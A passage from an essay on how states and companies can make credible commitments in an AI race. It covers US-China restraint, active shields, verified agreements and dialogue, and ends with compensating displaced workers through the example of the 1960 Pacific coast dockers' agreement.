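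The United States might also take the chips back by force. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as an attack began, so the United States would have to strike the host and the rival at once. But the host would have to recognise an attack within minutes and be brave enough to act. The host could also use its position for blackmail, or fail to protect the chips from an attack like Iran's on Amazon's data centres.

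#### Active shields

An active shield is a weapon that works only in defence. Drexler proposed the idea in *Engines of Creation*, his 1980s book on nanotechnology. Most defensive weapons can also help an attacker, but a weapon with good enough sensors and software could stay locked until it detected an enemy attack. If most of a country's arsenal worked this way, its rivals would have much less reason to fear it.

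The locks would have to resist tampering, and rivals would need to be able to check them. Rivals would also have to be sure that the country wasn't secretly building ordinary weapons. Nuclear powers already use electronic locks to prevent an unauthorised launch, which shows that reliable locks are possible. But those locks restrain individual officers, whereas the locks on an active shield would have to restrain the government that built it.

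The sensors are another weak point. A government that wanted to attack could fake evidence of an enemy strike to unlock its weapons. An enemy could jam the sensors so that the weapons stayed locked during a real attack. During negotiations, each side would also have reason to propose tests it secretly knew how to cheat.

A simpler lock could depend on location. A missile that disabled itself on entering a rival's airspace would only need to detect its location, which is much easier than determining who started a war. But that missile couldn't retaliate against the rival either. A nuclear power that restricted all its missiles this way would give up its deterrent, so such locks suit new weapons that AI makes possible better than existing nuclear forces.

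### Why uncertainty makes restraint easier

Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it very hard to make its restraint credible to a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Doing so might require several measures together, as well as technical breakthroughs. They think restraint is much more promising if the rival has doubts, which they consider more likely.

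An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a rival would attack if it saw more than a 10% chance of losing its independence. It thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 12%, so the rival attacks. If American promises reduced the 80% to 60%, the chance would be 9% and the rival would wait. But if the rival were certain that the United States would get a decisive advantage, the promises would have to reduce the 80% to 10% or less to prevent an attack.

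Restraint also doesn't have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up. A promise that was reliable for five years might be enough if the two countries would be evenly matched by then.

However, a gesture of restraint could make a rival more afraid. If the Pentagon suddenly promised never to strike first with weapons designed by AI, other governments might infer that it was about to have some. Patell and Guest think the benefits of such promises would probably outweigh this risk. The balance would be better if the United States made its promises early, as part of a general policy, rather than just after a breakthrough.

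### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Reassurance is only one way to discourage an attack. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller divides the options into three strategies: protect and pre-empt, threaten and respond, and reassure and reward.

Protection makes an attack less likely to succeed. It works whether or not the rival trusts anyone, but the defender has to pay for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Mueller also counts pre-emptive attacks on the rival's forces as protection, although they could start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent.

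Threats can be cheaper for a country that already has powerful armed forces. They are more convincing against a large attack than against a small or secret one. If the country sets a precise red line, a rival learns what will bring retaliation, but also how far it can safely go. Threatening equal damage to the attacker's own AI industry is not enough either, because a country that was losing the race might welcome that exchange.

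Reassurance makes peace more attractive. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders attacked the United States in 1941 because they thought their position would become desperate if they didn't. He suggests joint AI projects, more openness, or even leaving American AI facilities vulnerable to attack as a guarantee of America's good behaviour. But reputations change slowly, and suspicious governments notice whatever confirms their suspicions. He therefore expects reassurance to work better on other countries than on China, at least at first. Rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, because both sides then have a reason to keep the agreement.

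The three strategies can conflict. A country can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may make the rival less suspicious but also better able to attack. The forces a country needs for retaliation can look like preparation for a first strike. Mueller therefore favours measures that help one strategy without harming the others, such as spare capacity and better ways to trace a cyberattack to its source.

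#### Preparing to live with a rival's AGI

The "rideout" strategy that Frelinger and Mueller proposed in 2026 is mostly a form of protection. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter new military abilities AI gives its rivals. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep options open, whoever reaches AGI first.

Stronger defences could also reduce an incumbent's temptation to attack. In Patell and Guest's formula, they lower V, the loss that a state expects if its rival gains an advantage and uses it. A state that can withstand a rival's AGI has less reason to stop the rival from building it and doesn't have to believe the rival's promises. But nobody knows what AGI will make possible, so a government could spend heavily on the wrong defences. Some defences could also alarm a rival. For example, a missile shield good enough to stop a first strike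 might also stop the rival's retaliation.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr combines resilience with promises. He suggests that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects, which is the opposite of what MAIM requires. He admits that the two countries don't trust each other enough for pledges alone to work, so he also wants better intelligence and continued investment in AI. His plan relies on AI improving in many small, uneven steps, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. A sudden leap would make the pledges much harder to keep.

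#### Verified agreements

A verified agreement goes further than a promise of restraint because it binds both sides and lets each check the other. It could also deal with the power shift itself by limiting what either side builds. But inspectors would need to see what both governments want to hide, and each side may want the other to go first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Baruch Plan.

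Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, propose a narrower approach than limiting AI in general. The leading countries and companies would form a "cartel" that kept military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for example by requiring military systems to run on distinct hardware. Inspectors could then monitor those systems without examining every commercial data centre. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. This might make some weapons easier to control, but it would do little to control a general-purpose AI system that is dangerous because it can do almost anything.

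For a state facing a rival with nuclear weapons, resilience is the best place to start, because it needs no agreement and works even if promises are broken. Restraint also helps, because when a rival is unsure, small changes in its beliefs can matter. Verified limits would reassure the rival most if governments could agree on them, but they will take the longest to arrange.

#### Talks between the United States and China

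Any of these plans would be easier to carry out if American and Chinese officials talked regularly. Mueller recommends a dialogue on risks that worry both countries and on uses of AI that would benefit both. Mazarr suggests starting with the risk that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a modest precedent in November 2024, when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement didn't provide for inspections or limit AI development.

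Patell and Guest warn that private assurances are weak evidence of good intentions, since a hostile government would give them too. But regular meetings can help with the problem of changing intentions, because each new government can repeat its predecessor's promises and answer questions about them. A government can also use the meetings to learn whether the other side believes its promises, before that side decides to attack.

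The timing of the talks affects what they can achieve. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) divides the US–China race into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. It expects rivalry and the need for coordination to conflict in every phase. The best time for a bargain is probably the first phase, because each country can still offer to hold back. Once only one has AGI, the other has much less to offer and more reason to doubt what it is told. But the phases may be hard to tell apart, and governments that wait for a clear sign that AGI is close could miss their chance.

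### Compensating losers at home

Workers and professions that lose income to a technology are easier to reassure than states, because courts can enforce a contract between a company and its employees. The main ways to compensate them are a buyout, a share of the profits, or a share of control.

A buyout is a single payment in return for accepting the technology. Once people have the money, they don't have to trust a promise about the future. But someone has to raise the money before the technology has earned anything, and both sides have to guess how large the losses will be. Bonds are less secure than cash. Inflation soon reduced the value of the samurai's bonds, which also did nothing to replace the status the samurai had lost.

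Profit-sharing avoids the need to guess in advance how much to pay, because the payments grow with the technology's profits. But a company can move its profits elsewhere, and a government can repeal the law that requires the company to share them. Shares in the company are safer than a promise of annual payments because shareholders have legal rights, though a small shareholder has little influence over what the company does.

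Shared control gives the losers a way to enforce the rest of the bargain. Acemoglu and James Robinson interpret the spread of democracy this way. A rich elite could go back on a promise to help the poor, but once the poor could vote, they had some power to enforce it. The experiment on the political Coase theorem offers modest support, because commitment still improved outcomes when players had to give up some political power to make it possible. But people with a veto can use it to block the technology altogether.

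Dockers on the Pacific coast of the United States accepted a combination of these methods in 1960. Their union had long protected jobs with rules that limited the size of loads and required more workers than a task needed. Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement, the union let employers drop many of them and bring in machines. In return, the employers paid about $5 million a year into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed wages, and promised not to lay off any fully registered docker because of the changes. Dockers without full registration did not get the same protection.

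The agreement ended most of the union's resistance, and cargo moved much faster. The dockers could trust it partly because their union still helped decide who worked on the docks and could close every port on the coast if the employers stopped paying. A profession that AI could replace completely would be unable to threaten a shutdown, so it would need to secure its payments or legal rights before the technology was ready.

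Shipping containers then eliminated more work than the dockers had expected, and some of the remaining work moved to warehouses away from the docks. In 1971 the dockers went on strike for more than four months in all, partly over who would pack and unpack the containers. The bargain had lasted 11 years, but the two sides had set its price before they knew how much work the containers would eliminate.
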